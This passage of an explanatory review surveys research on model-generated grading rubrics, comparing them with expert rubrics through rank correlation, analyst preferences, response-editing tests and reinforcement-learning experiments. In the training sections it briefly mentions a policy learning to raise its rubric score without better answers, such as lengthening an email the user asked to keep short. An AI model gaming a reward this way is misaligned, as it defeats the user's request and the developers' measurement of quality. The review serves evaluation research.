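| RubricRM-8B | 0.26 | 35% | 6% | 188 |

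Chen, Li and colleagues trained the GenRubric models to write rubrics, and RubricRM-8B is the generator released with OpenRubrics. Each correlation has a sampling error of roughly 0.03, so GenRubric-14B's lead of 0.02 over GPT-5.2 could be due to chance.

A correlation of 0.46 sounds low, but experts don't agree perfectly either. In the clinical study by Shah and colleagues, two clinicians' rubrics for the same case correlated at only 0.38 to 0.43. The best generated rubrics may therefore agree with an expert about as well as a second expert would. The comparison is loose because the material differs, and on the health prompts alone the generated rubrics did worse than the clinicians:

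| Domain | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GenRubric-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Finance | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Law | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Research reports | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The mix of strong and weak models also makes these figures hard to interpret. If GPT-5.2's answer usually beats Qwen3-4B's, almost any sensible rubric will agree with the expert one on that pair, even a rubric with nothing specific to the prompt. A useful baseline would be one fixed ranking of the eight models, applied to every prompt. Chen, Li and colleagues don't report one, but they did repeat the comparison using only the three responses that the expert rubric scored highest. The correlations fell to 0.18 for GenRubric-14B, 0.17 for GPT-5.2 and 0.16 for Claude. Some drop is expected because good responses are harder to tell apart, but a developer of a strong model needs a rubric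 that can distinguish between them.

### How GenRubric learns without human labels

Chen, Li and colleagues trained rubric writers without the human preferences or expert rubrics that such training usually requires. They first fine-tuned each model on about 207,000 existing prompts with model-written rubrics, which taught it the format and raised the 14B model's correlation from 0.16 to 0.38. Reinforcement learning then raised the correlation to 0.46.

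In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes eight rubrics for a prompt. A second model, which doesn't change during training, writes one response to satisfy each rubric. It then scores all eight responses against all eight rubrics. A rubric earns a high reward if the response written for it also does well on the others:

rewardᵢ = (1/m) × Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ / Pⱼ)

Here m is the number of usable rubrics, sᵢⱼ is the score that rubric j gives to the response written for rubric i, and Pⱼ is the highest score rubric j allows.

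For the walking tour, a rubric that mentions only the three sights and the two hours might lead to a plan with no rest breaks. That plan would lose points on other rubrics in the batch that mention breaks, so the first rubric would get a low reward. A rubric that covered all four requirements would lead to a plan that scored well on nearly every rubric.

Smaller rewards encourage rubrics and criteria that separate the eight responses, and a penalty discourages criteria that always give the same verdicts as each other. These additions have little effect. For the 8B model, the main reward alone raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.44, and adding the rest brought it to 0.45.

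This method can spread a requirement that some of the model's rubrics include, but it can't add one that they all miss. In the RubricBench question about savings with no interest rate, eight rubrics might all require correct arithmetic. Every response would then calculate a figure and satisfy every rubric, so the reward would be high. The main reward also favors long rubrics, because a response written to satisfy more requirements is likely to meet more of the other rubrics' requirements.

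### Do longer rubrics win by avoiding ties?

GenRubric's rubrics are about twice as long as GPT-5.2's and, judging by the average length of a criterion, contain more than three times as many criteria. More criteria allow more distinct scores and so fewer ties.

Ties hurt the models that write short rubrics. Picking one of eight responses at random would give a Top-1 consistency of at least 12.5%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 6%, even though its rankings correlate positively with the experts'. A rubric can do worse than a random pick on this measure if it often ties several responses for first place. By contrast, GenRubric-4B has a slightly lower correlation than GPT-5.2 but does better on both measures that penalize ties.

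The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much ties contribute. Suppose a generated rubric ties a share t of the pairs and orders a share a of the others correctly, while the expert rubric has no ties. Pairwise accuracy is then (1 − t)a. Kendall's τ_b, a rank correlation based on pairs, is √(1 − t) × (2a − 1). Chen, Li and colleagues report both measures, so one can solve for t and a:

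| Rubric writer | Pairs tied | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GenRubric-14B | 13% | 70% |
| GenRubric-14B before reinforcement learning | 12% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35% | 64% |

On these estimates, GenRubric-14B's lead over GPT-5.2 and Claude in pairwise accuracy comes mostly from having fewer ties. If a coin flip settled each tie, GenRubric-14B would get about 67% of pairs right, GPT-5.2 66% and Claude 65%. Reinforcement learning still seems to have improved the model, because accuracy on the untied pairs rose while the share of ties hardly changed. The estimates are approximate, since expert rubrics sometimes give two responses the same score, and the published correlations leave out prompts on which a rubric gave all eight responses the same score.

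Tkachenko and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly. For each prompt, they pooled all the criteria from GPT-5.1's five drafts without removing duplicates, giving rubrics of about 103 criteria. The average correlation with expert rubrics was 0.40, compared with 0.36 for the best single draft, which had about 21 criteria. Pooling added few new ideas, so much of this gain probably came from finer scores and averaging out mistakes. Their method, Rubricon, reached 0.43 with only 32 criteria, which suggests that the choice of criteria matters more than their number.

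### What the rubric writer has seen

Rubricon's correlations come from four benchmarks with expert rubrics, including ProfBench and ACE, a set of everyday consumer tasks such as shopping and cooking. The eight responses to each prompt came from GPT, Claude and Gemini models, several of them stronger than the GPT-5.1 model that wrote the rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues gave some methods much more information than others:

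| Method | Information | ProfBench | ACE | PRBench | HealthBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubricon | Prompt and extras | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| RRD | Prompt and extras | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Coding agent | Prompt and extras | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| QSRG | Prompt and extras | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| QSRG | Prompt only | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
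| OpenRubrics | Prompt only | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The extra inputs were sample responses from GPT-5.1 and a much weaker Llama model. For PRBench they also included an expert's step-by-step reasoning about the task, and for HealthBench an expert's answer. None of the methods were given the expert rubrics, but an expert's reasoning about a legal problem probably reveals much of what an expert would put in a rubric for it.

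QSRG, a generator trained to write rubrics for research reports, was tested with and without the extras. They raised its correlation by 0.13 on PRBench and 0.11 on HealthBench. Its correlation fell on ProfBench, but that could be chance because the test had only 28 tasks. Rubricon's lead over the two prompt-only methods is therefore partly due to having more information, whereas its smaller lead over RRD comes from a fair comparison.

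Correlations from different studies can't be compared directly. The OpenRubrics generator scored 0.07 on PRBench in Tkachenko and colleagues' tests, but 0.34 on finance and 0.31 on law in Chen, Li and colleagues' tests, which used PRBench's harder tasks. One possible reason is that Tkachenko and colleagues' judge is given the response and a single criterion but not the prompt, so it can't check a criterion such as "follows the requested format". The two studies also used different sets of responses.

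### Rankings ignore how high the scores are

If a generated rubric gave every response 20 points more than the expert rubric did, the rank correlation would still be 1. The extra points wouldn't matter for choosing between responses, but they would inflate the results of a benchmark that reports how much of a task an AI agent has completed.

Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* that generated rubrics tend to be too generous in this way. They had two models write checklists for paper reproduction, the task in PaperBench, in four settings. They then compared the checklists with the reference rubrics by meaning and by the scores they produced. The augmented settings produced scores substantially closer to those from the reference rubrics, and the best setting came close to the human baseline. Similarity in meaning improved less. The generated rubrics also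 tended to split the work too finely and adapt too little to the paper's field.

*FinAutoRubric* provides figures for both order and level. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *FinAutoRubric*, built a system that writes rubrics for financial research questions, and compared it with simpler methods using the same model. On the 50 questions from BigFinanceBench, one of three finance benchmarks they used, the results against the expert rubrics were:

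| Method | τ_b | Average score difference (points out of 100) | Expert criteria matched, ignoring values | Expert criteria matched, with values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinAutoRubric | 0.62 | 19.0 | 78% | 61% |
| TICK | 0.52 | 31.1 | 74% | 21% |
| Single prompt | 0.49 | 26.3 | 65% | 33% |
| Qworld | 0.42 | 26.1 | 92% | 24% |

The last two columns show why matching text can mislead. Qworld, which expands a question into many scenarios and perspectives, covers nearly all the topics in the expert rubrics, but its rankings of responses agree least with the rankings those rubrics produce. In finance, a response can meet a criterion such as "states the company's net debt" even if its figure is wrong. The criterion is useful for ranking only if it includes the correct figure, which a model has to do research to find.

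FinAutoRubric's advantage was less clear elsewhere. It led on Finance Agent Benchmark, with a τ_b of 0.68 against 0.62 for TICK. It came second on FrontierFinance, with 0.51 against 0.54 for a method that gathers criteria from web pages. Both differences are within sampling error.

### Finance analysts choose between rubrics

All of these correlations treat the expert rubric as correct, so any differences would count against a generated rubric even if it were better. Lee and colleagues tested this possibility by asking three of their in-house analysts which rubric they would rather grade with. Each analyst saw the same 45 questions, 15 from each benchmark, with the two rubrics unlabeled and no reference answer.

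| Benchmark | Preferred generated | Tie | Preferred expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierFinance | 42 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 33 | 2 | 10 |
| BigFinanceBench | 32 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 107 | 7 | 21 |

The generated rubrics won 79% of the 135 judgments, and each analyst preferred them on at least 34 of the 45 questions. The generated rubrics did best on FrontierFinance, where their rankings agreed least with the expert ones. The analysts complained that FrontierFinance's expert rubrics gave points for facts the question hadn't asked for, so the low correlation there may reflect faults in the expert rubrics.

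Three of the 45 expert rubrics also contained factual errors, including one that listed two of Intel's business lines as shrinking in 2024 when both grew.

For the generated rubrics, finance experts first wrote general guidance on evidence, calculations and points, and screened a bank of model-written criteria for 200 common tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol then spent up to an hour on each question, searching for sources and calculating the correct values. Claude Opus 5 reopened the sources, repeated the calculations and reviewed the finished rubric. Neither model saw a reference answer or any of the responses. The people who wrote the questions and reference answers had also written or audited the expert rubrics. The test therefore shows that models can produce better finance rubrics than the expert ones used here if they do a lot of research and have some human guidance, but it provides little evidence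 about rubrics written from the prompt alone.

The blinding was also imperfect. Generated rubrics divided 100 points into tenths of a point, while expert rubrics used whole numbers, so an analyst could have learned to tell them apart. Two of the analysts used an AI assistant to check figures, and one of them also had it draft the written reasons. Because the analysts work in the organization that built the system, they may share the preferences in its guidance.

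The analysts disagreed about what makes a rubric good. One wanted most of the points to go to a usable final answer and objected to expert rubrics that rewarded half-finished work. Another wanted credit for every step, so that a grader could see where a calculation went wrong, and for that reason preferred the expert rubric on six BigFinanceBench questions. All three disliked a generated rubric that gave half its points for a new chief executive's name and start date, though the question was mostly about how the share price reacted.

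Lee and colleagues also checked the rubrics against experts' scores for responses to ten ProfBench finance tasks. FinAutoRubric ordered 22 of 26 pairs as the experts had (85%), compared with 16 of 27 (59%) for rubrics from a single prompt. With so few pairs, the true figure for FinAutoRubric could be from about 70% to 96%. The experts had scored the responses using ProfBench's own rubric, so this test still depends on a human-written rubric.

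### Researchers choose between rubrics for literature questions

Human-written rubrics also lost in a test of long answers to computer science questions. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked five experts with postgraduate degrees to rank three rubrics for each of 25 questions:

- **Pooled.** Claude Opus 4 extracted important points from reports on the question and merged them into one list. This is the group's own method.
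- **Model knowledge.** A language model wrote the rubric from what it already knew, following the method of an earlier benchmark.
- **Human-written.** People had developed a rubric for the question as part of OpenScholar, an earlier project on answering scientific questions.

Each ranking counts as three head-to-head matches, and each type of rubric was in 50 of them. The pooled rubrics won 70% of their matches, the model-knowledge rubrics 40%, and the human-written rubrics 28%.

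The design favored the pooled rubrics in two ways. Two of the experts' criteria, how much important content a rubric covered and how comprehensive that coverage was, reward a longer list, whether or not the extra items help separate good answers from bad. The third was how useful the rubric would have been for the task they had just finished, which was reading and ranking three AI-written reports on the same question. A rubric drawn from such reports would naturally include points that were fresh in the experts' minds, while someone who wrote a rubric before the reports existed couldn't have known which points would come up.

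Hwang and colleagues don't mention hiding each rubric's source from the experts. They found that their experts had different ideas of a good answer. When two experts ranked the same reports, they agreed on only 55% of comparisons, so another five experts might have ranked the rubrics differently.

The model-knowledge rubrics are a fairer comparison with the human-written ones because they were not drawn from reports. They won 20 of their 50 matches, against 14 for the human-written rubrics. That difference is too small to show that the model's rubrics were better, but the results show no sign of the large human advantage that Zhou and colleagues measured on RubricBench.

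## Editing responses to see whether two rubrics move together

Rank correlation shows whether two rubrics rank existing responses similarly. But developers often want to know about changes, such as whether a new model version has become worse, or whether revising an answer to satisfy a generated rubric would also satisfy an expert. Skalnes and colleagues test this by editing a response to suit one rubric and scoring the result on the other, a method they call interventional transfer.

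### How the method works

A language model answers a prompt, and a judge marks the answer against two rubrics. The model then gets its answer back, along with the criteria from one rubric, sorted into those the answer meets and those it misses. It must rewrite the answer to meet every criterion, changing as little as possible and never mentioning the rubric. The judge marks the new version against the other rubric, which the model did not see while editing. In the reverse test, the model rewrites the answer to fail every criterion.

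The transfer score, Q, is the net number of criteria on the other rubric that changed in the intended direction, divided by the number that could have:

Q (edit to pass) = (criteria met after − criteria met before) / criteria missed before

Q (edit to fail) = (criteria met before − criteria met after) / criteria met before

Q is 1 if every criterion that could change does, 0 if gains and losses cancel out, and negative if losses exceed gains. Skalnes and colleagues add up the criteria from all prompts before dividing.

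Both rubrics for the walking tour required three sights and a two-hour limit. The human-written one also required rest breaks and an accessible route, while the generated one added suitability for elderly visitors, history, opening hours and a friendly tone. Suppose a friendly plan covers three sights in two hours but has no breaks, history or opening hours and ends with a climb up the cathedral tower. To pass the generated rubric, the model adds history and opening hours and replaces the climb with a visit to the nave. The route is now accessible, so the plan meets three of the human-written criteria instead of two, and Q = (3 − 2) / 2 = 0.5. If the extra history made the tour run past two hours, the plan would still meet only two of those criteria, and Q would be 0.

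To make the plan fail the generated rubric, the model might drop a sight, stretch the tour to three hours and make the tone curt. The plan would then fail both of the human-written criteria it had met, so Q = (2 − 0) / 2 = 1.

### Why a high correlation isn't enough

Two rubrics can rank existing responses in the same order and still fail this test. In the earlier example, a rubric for rest breaks and one for level routes ranked plans alike, perhaps because careful planners provide both. But rerouting a careless plan along flatter streets raises only its level-route score, because the edit adds no places to rest.

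Skalnes and colleagues illustrate this with invented scores. Scores from the two rubrics correlate at 1.00 across one model's answers to different prompts, and at 0.95 across different models' answers to one prompt. But editing answers to pass every generated criterion raises the average expert score by only 0.125 on a scale up to 1.

### Results on 105 medical prompts

The experiment used the same HealthBench prompts and the same three rubric generators (Qwen, DeepSeek and Opus 5) as the group's matching tests. The prompts came in equal numbers from the benchmark's seven themes and excluded its hard subset. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote and edited the answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each one three times, and the majority verdict counted. Every criterion had equal weight.

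| Edit the answer to | Score it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the generated rubric | Expert rubric | Loses 55–70% of the criteria it had met |
| Fail the expert rubric | Generated rubric | Loses 40–65% of the criteria it had met |
| Pass the generated rubric | Expert rubric | Gains 11% of the missed criteria for Opus 5, no significant share for the others |
| Pass the expert rubric | Generated rubric | Significant gain only for Qwen |

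Edits that lowered an answer's score on one rubric therefore also lowered its score on the other by a lot, while edits that raised one score hardly raised the other. Editing answers to pass Opus 5's rubrics raised their scores on the expert rubrics significantly more than editing them to pass Qwen's, which produced no gain. The result for DeepSeek's rubrics fell in between and could not be distinguished from either.

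Skalnes and colleagues also applied four older measures, including text matching and rank correlation, to the same rubrics. All the results were between 0.3 and 0.75 on scales up to 1, and few of the differences between generators were significant. A developer who saw only those figures might conclude that the rubrics were moderately good for any purpose.

### One criterion at a time

Skalnes and colleagues also edited answers for one criterion at a time, starting from the original answer each time. When GPT-5.6-Terra edited its answer to meet a generated criterion it had missed, nothing improved on the expert rubric in 82% to 87% of cases. When it edited the answer to fail a generated criterion it had met, nothing got worse on the expert rubric in 47% to 57% of cases.

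Some independence is normal, because even criteria in the same expert rubric are meant to check different things. The next table shows how often editing for one criterion also moved at least one other expert criterion:

| Criterion edited | Missed, then fixed | Met, then failed |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 13–18% | 43–53% |
| Expert | 29% | 53% |

Generated criteria that the answer already met were almost as closely tied to the expert rubric as the expert's own criteria were to one another, but those the answer missed were only about half as closely tied.

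A likely explanation is that a strong model already does the obvious things, which physicians and rubric generators both list. The things it leaves out are more specific, and the two lists are less likely to share them. Text matching is consistent with this, since generated criteria that the answers met had an average similarity of about 4.5 out of 9 to the nearest expert criterion, compared with about 3.5 for criteria they missed.

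For example, in Dhole and Agichtein's study, one of Qwen3-14B's criteria for the HealthBench prompt from a user in labor at a rural health post is that the response should acknowledge uncertainty. An answer that already recommends a transfer could meet this criterion with one more sentence, but it would still lack the physicians' advice about raising the hips or massaging the uterus.

### Using generated rubrics to detect decline

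A developer who changes a model's instructions might score its answers with generated rubrics before and after the change. These results suggest that a large drop in those scores would usually mean a drop on expert rubrics too. DeepSeek's rubrics would be the best of the three for detecting such a decline, because scores on them fell about 10 points more than on the others when GPT-5.6-Terra edited answers to fail the expert rubric.

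Those edits damage everything the rubric checks at once, but in practice an answer may get worse through one dangerous mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model that had not seen the rubric insert a single clinical error into each answer, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or false reassurance, and leave the rest unchanged. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the pairs of original and edited answers. In about 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

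Even the physicians' own HealthBench rubrics most often gave both versions the same score. If a tie counts as half, the original won 59.9% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It won a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 types of error. A rubric catches a wrong dose only if its writer specified the right one, and wrong doses were among the errors caught least often, though the reviewers agreed that they mattered.

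Generated rubrics have the same weakness. Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, making one change to each answer, such as removing a warning. With rubrics from GPT-4o, the judge scored the original higher in 30% of pairs and tied the two in 69%. With their own method, which looks up medical sources before writing the rubric, the judge scored the original higher in 38% of pairs. Without a rubric, it did so in 18.5%.

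### Using generated rubrics as a target

Chen, Maiga and colleagues also tested whether generated rubrics can guide improvements, with more encouraging results. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 254 HealthBench prompts. A larger model compared each answer with a rubric and listed the changes to make, and the small model carried them out. A judge then scored the new answers on the physicians' rubrics:

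| Source of the changes | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique, no rubric | 59.0% | 64.4% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o's rubric | 59.0% | 65.7% | 6.7 |
| Rubric from looked-up sources | 59.0% | 68.2% | 9.2 |
| Physicians' rubric | 58.9% | 74.1% | 15.2 |

The best generated rubrics recovered about 22% of the missing score, twice what Opus 5's rubrics achieved in the other experiment. But self-critique alone recovered 13%, so much of the gain came simply from revising the answer. Beyond self-critique, GPT-4o's rubrics added 1.2 points, the rubrics from looked-up sources added 3.7, and the physicians' rubrics added 9.7.

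The weaker starting model probably helped too, because an eight-billion-parameter model's answers are more likely to lack something obvious that any sensible rubric would include. A developer improving a weak model may therefore get more from generated rubrics than one improving a model like GPT-5.6-Terra, where the rubrics have to catch less obvious omissions.

Even with the physicians' rubrics as a guide, the answers reached only 74.1%. The instructions barred the editing model from adding new medical facts, so it would have been unable to meet some criteria. Interventional transfer also depends on how well the model edits. If the model fails to meet some of the criteria it was given, Q will understate how closely the rubrics are related.

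### How much of the asymmetry is lost text?

Editing an answer to fail a rubric is a much bigger change than editing it to pass, despite the instruction to change as little as possible:

| Edit | Words added or removed | Length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the generated rubric | 78 | 146% |
| Pass the expert rubric | 118 | 123% |
| Fail the expert rubric | 277 | 62% |
| Fail the generated rubric | 339 | 42% |

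An answer that loses more than half its text will probably fail many criteria on any rubric. Suppose each expert criterion depends on one passage, and the model deletes passages at random. An answer cut to 42% of its length would then fail 58% of the criteria it had met, which is within the observed range of 55% to 70%. A loss this large could therefore occur even if the generated rubric did not resemble the expert one.

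Ordinary differences in length have a much smaller effect. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, corrects for length on HealthBench's hard subset by subtracting 7.84 points per extra 1,000 characters. Its figures imply that GPT-5.6-sol's answers on that subset average about 1,700 characters. If GPT-5.6-Terra's are similar, cutting 58% removes about 1,000 characters, which corresponds to roughly 8 points. Losing 55% to 70% of the criteria would lower the score by about 40 points if the answer had met two thirds of them, so shortening would explain only about a fifth of that drop.

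The two estimates differ because a random cut doesn't preserve the important points the way a concise writer does. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, answers from one family of models were 2.3 times as long as those from another, yet the average scores were almost equal, at 0.868 and 0.875. The edits meant to make responses fail removed content that a rubric asked for, so their effect could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

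The single-criterion edits are a better test because the edits meant to make answers fail a criterion left them at 92% of their original length. The asymmetry remained, but even small cuts could produce some of it. If an answer meets seven expert criteria and each has an independent 8% chance of being lost, at least one will be lost 44% of the time (1 − 0.92⁷). The observed figure was 43% to 53%. Random cuts would probably cause fewer losses than this calculation suggests, since answers often repeat their main points.

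*Compared to What?* (2026), which studies edits to prompts, recommends comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text but keeps its meaning. For edits to responses, this control would show how many criteria change because of rewording or an inconsistent judge. A second control, cutting the same amount of text at random, would show how much damage comes from shortening alone. Skalnes and colleagues cite the paraphrasing proposal but report neither control.

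Edits to pass a generated rubric made answers longer, so lost text can't explain why those edits gained so little. Longer answers usually score higher. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers, and scores rose with length for both. There is therefore firmer evidence that generated rubrics make poor targets for a strong model than that they detect declines in quality well.

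Neither result holds for every model. The main findings come only from GPT-5.6-Terra's answers. Skalnes and colleagues found the same asymmetry with most of the other models they tried, but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

### How good is the expert rubric as a standard?

Interventional transfer uses the expert rubric as the measure of a good answer, but a test on physicians' own answers raises doubts about that choice. Dhole and Agichtein had tested rubrics by whether a physician's answer scored higher than a deliberately poor one, which they produced by telling a model to follow a rubric written for an unrelated prompt. When Skalnes and colleagues repeated the test on the 92 prompts that had a physician's answer, that answer scored higher on the expert rubric only about 60% of the time.

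The poor answer didn't necessarily win the other 40%, because ties count as failures. The two kinds of answer also seem to have been close in quality to begin with. Following an unrelated rubric lowered the expert score of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that wrote them, from 0.58 to 0.41. That is still above the 0.37 that physicians' answers averaged in Dhole and Agichtein's tests, although those tests used different scoring and prompts.

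Physicians' answers also score modestly on HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark. They averaged 43.7 out of 100, even with unlimited time and internet access, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Physicians' scores may be modest partly because their answers are short. In *WHBench* (2026), a test of questions on women's health, clinicians' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. A short answer has less room to meet a long list of criteria, even if it contains what the patient most needs to know.

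Expert rubrics can also contain conflicting criteria. For the user in labor, the physicians' rubric gives 7 points for saying that "light pressure" may help a prolonged labor progress, but takes away 10 for advising "light abdominal pressure" to stimulate contractions. An edit that earned the 7 points could easily lose the 10, so the expert rubrics themselves may be part of the reason edited responses don't score higher on them.

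## What happens when models are trained on each kind of rubric

A generated rubric that does poorly in editing tests, where it guides the revision of a single answer, might still improve a model trained with it on thousands of prompts. It might also teach the model to raise its score without improving its answers. Two groups tested this in 2025 by training the same model on human-written and on generated rubrics.

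### From criteria to reward

The reward for a response is its rubric score, the weighted share of criteria passed. Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and GRPO compares each response's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four walking-tour plans score 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. Their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so training makes the last plan more likely and the first less likely.

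Only differences within the group matter. If all four plans include three sights, deleting that criterion would leave the advantages unchanged. If none of them includes rest breaks, the policy can't learn to add them, even from a perfect rubric, until one of its plans happens to include them.

### Human-written rubrics against o3-mini's

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts and, separately, on 1,864 prompts in science and mathematics. People had written a rubric for each prompt, and o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, wrote another. In a further condition, o3-mini rated responses directly, without a rubric. The results for everyday prompts were:

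| Training reward | Rubric score | Win rate | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4 | 39.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| o3-mini's direct rating | 58.8 | 51.3 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| o3-mini's rubrics | 58.8 | 52.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human-written plus added criteria | 63.2 | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

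The first two columns show results on 487 held-out prompts from the same collection, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rubric score is the weighted share of human-written criteria met, and the win rate is how often the judge chose the model's answer over a comparison answer. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are public sets of user requests on which a model judge also compares answers. The length-controlled column corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

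For science and mathematics, the last two columns give accuracy on questions with answer keys:

| Training reward | Rubric score | Win rate | GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.6 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 79.2 |
| o3-mini's direct rating | 36.7 | 44.0 | 34.5 | 79.1 |
| o3-mini's rubrics | 37.1 | 46.4 | 36.6 | 79.2 |
| Human-written rubrics | 39.2 | 51.8 | 36.2 | 79.9 |
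| Human-written plus added criteria | 41.5 | 56.5 | 38.1 | 80.5 |

Models trained on human-written rubrics did better on seven of the nine measures. Their 9.4-point lead in win rate in the everyday domain is larger than the sampling error of about six points, but their 5.4-point lead in science could be due to chance. In both domains, training on o3-mini's rubrics raised rubric scores about 60% as much as training on human-written ones.

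Rubric-graded tests favor the model trained on human-written rubrics, because the test rubrics follow the same annotation rules as its training rubrics. Its advantage almost disappears on tests with answer keys, which don't have this bias. On GPQA-Diamond, the model trained on generated rubrics was ahead by 0.4 points, less than one question out of 198.

Response length may explain some of the remaining gap. On AlpacaEval, training on human-written rubrics gave a score 6.9 points higher than training on model-written ones before the correction for length, but 0.2 points lower after it. Neither kind of rubric raised the corrected score above the original model's. The win rate on held-out prompts isn't corrected for length.

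Having o3-mini write rubrics was also hardly better than having it rate answers directly. But o3-mini is far behind the models of late 2026, so the size of the advantage of human-written rubrics may have changed.

### Adding criteria during training

A rubric written before training can't cover everything the policy will do. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, the rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, another adds an irrelevant remark about solubility, and both get full marks.

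Their remedy, OnlineRubrics, compares responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier version. For each prompt, o3-mini takes eight such pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. Removing duplicates leaves about eight new criteria, which are added to the human-written ones.

This improved every measure in both tables, including the length-controlled win rate. So o3-mini could improve a human-written rubric by comparing responses, even though its own rubrics were worse. Showing it one response at a time worked less well. The everyday win rate rose to 64.9%, but accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell to 33.6%, below the original model's. The method started from human-written rubrics, so these results don't show whether it could make up for a weak generated rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) also adapts the rubric during training, using the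 policy's errors to revise criteria and change their weights.

### What a reference answer adds

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, found no human advantage when the rubric writer had a good answer to work from. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others, using the physicians' rubrics:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
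|---|---|
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Direct rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Generated rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

For the rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10 instead of adding up criteria.

The reference answer raised the generated rubrics' score by 3.9 points, to about that of the physicians' rubrics. The remaining 1.1-point lead means little, since another run with rubrics written from reference answers scored 37.2%. The physicians' rubrics might have been expected to do better, because the test used the same kind of rubric. But the generated rubrics relied on experts too, because somebody has to supply a good answer for each prompt.

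The choice of rubric writer had a fairly small effect on scores. Without reference answers, rubrics from six models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. GPT-4o's rubrics led to the highest score, 0.6 points below that of the physicians' rubrics. Rubrics from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model did almost as well as those from a Qwen model ten times its size.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward and also graded the test. A model that had learned what GPT-4o-mini tends to accept would score better even on rubrics not used in its training. This could inflate every trained model's score, though not necessarily by the same amount.

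### Training on refined rubrics

Two later studies trained models on more elaborate generated rubrics. Neither reports a score for a model trained on physicians' rubrics, so their results can be used to compare generation methods with each other but not with physicians.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced RRD, the criterion-splitting method that other groups later tested on RubricBench. A model drafts a rubric after seeing eight sample responses. If more than two of the responses meet a criterion, the model proposes two narrower ones. The method discards criteria that overlap with others or that favor a weak model's responses over a strong model's. It stops after 15 rejections. In the best version, the criteria's weights are proportional to Σ^(−1/2)·1, where Σ is a matrix of how much the criteria's verdicts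 vary together and 1 is a vector of ones. This keeps a group of similar criteria from dominating the score.

Splitting criteria can go too far. In one example, a user wanted an email selling a website-speed service, "as short as possible". The first draft of the rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The refined version had 30, which rewarded case studies, statistics, a metaphor and named technologies. It dropped the word limit, leaving only one vague criterion about brevity. A policy trained on that rubric could earn more reward by writing a longer email.

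The training results were nevertheless positive. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for 4,000 general chat prompts, and GPT-OSS-120B judged the responses. Scores on HealthBench's hard subset were:

| Training reward | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.9% | 37.1% |
| Direct judgment, no rubric | 57.0% | 44.1% |
| One-pass rubric, written after seeing responses | 59.3% | 47.2% |
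| RRD, best version | 61.7% | 49.3% |

Models trained with refined rubrics scored 2.4 and 2.1 points higher than those trained with one-pass rubrics. The training rewards differed far more. Qwen3-4B's reward rose by 150% to 160% with RRD and by only 10% to 20% with one-pass rubrics. This is weak evidence of which model improved more, because each reward came from a different rubric.

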